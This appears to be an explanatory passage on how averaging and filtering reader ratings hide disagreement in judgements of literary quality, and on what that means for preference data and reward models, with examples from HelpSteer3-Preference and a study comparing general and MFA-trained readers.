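Perhaps different readers want different things, and literary quality doesn't lie on one endless scale. A single score would then reward the average taste. Suppose half of a site's readers love spare prose and half love ornate prose. A spare story gets 9 out of 10 from the first half and 3 from the second, an ornate one gets the reverse, and one written in a style between the two gets 7 from everyone. The in-between story has the highest average, 7 against 6, although it is nobody's favourite. Giving each group a story in the style it loves would raise the average to 9.

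The low agreement among general readers fits this view. Yet a score based on their choices could still look reliable, because averaging hides disagreement. If κ measures the agreement between single readers, the reliability of an average over n of them is roughly

nκ / [1 + (n − 1)κ].

For the 19 general readers who judged each prompted excerpt, this gives 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three MFA-trained readers. Another panel of 19 would probably produce a similar order, even though any two of its members would agree only slightly more often than chance.

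Data cleaning can hide disagreement too. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, from −3 (first answer strongly preferred) to +3 (second answer strongly preferred). They kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, partly because such a task might be "overly subjective". If five people gave −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the −3 and −2 would be dropped and the data would show a clear preference for the second answer. The published agreement of 0.89 was calculated after this filtering, and Wang and colleagues list the filtering as one of the reasons for it.

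MFA-trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did, which suggests that literary judgement isn't purely individual taste. Fein and colleagues cite a similar 1982 finding by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, whose expert writers largely agreed in their rankings of poetry and prose. But they note that MFA programmes assign very similar reading lists, so graduates may agree because they have learned to recognise good writing or because they have learned the same taste.

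In the study of famous authors, general readers slightly preferred the prompted models' excerpts to the trained writers', while MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the writers' excerpts. A reward model trained on one group's choices would therefore push the policy away from what the other group liked.

Fine-tuning, however, raised the models' share of wins in both groups, from about 27% to 58% in one and from about 57% to 70% in the other. The comparison is imperfect, because the fine-tuned condition used only one of the three models and 30 of the 50 authors. Still, the rise in both groups suggests that their tastes have something in common. Some improvements probably appeal to most readers while others divide them. A developer can't tell from one average score which kind it has found, but could from separate scores for each group, as long as the groups are chosen before anyone looks at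 the results.
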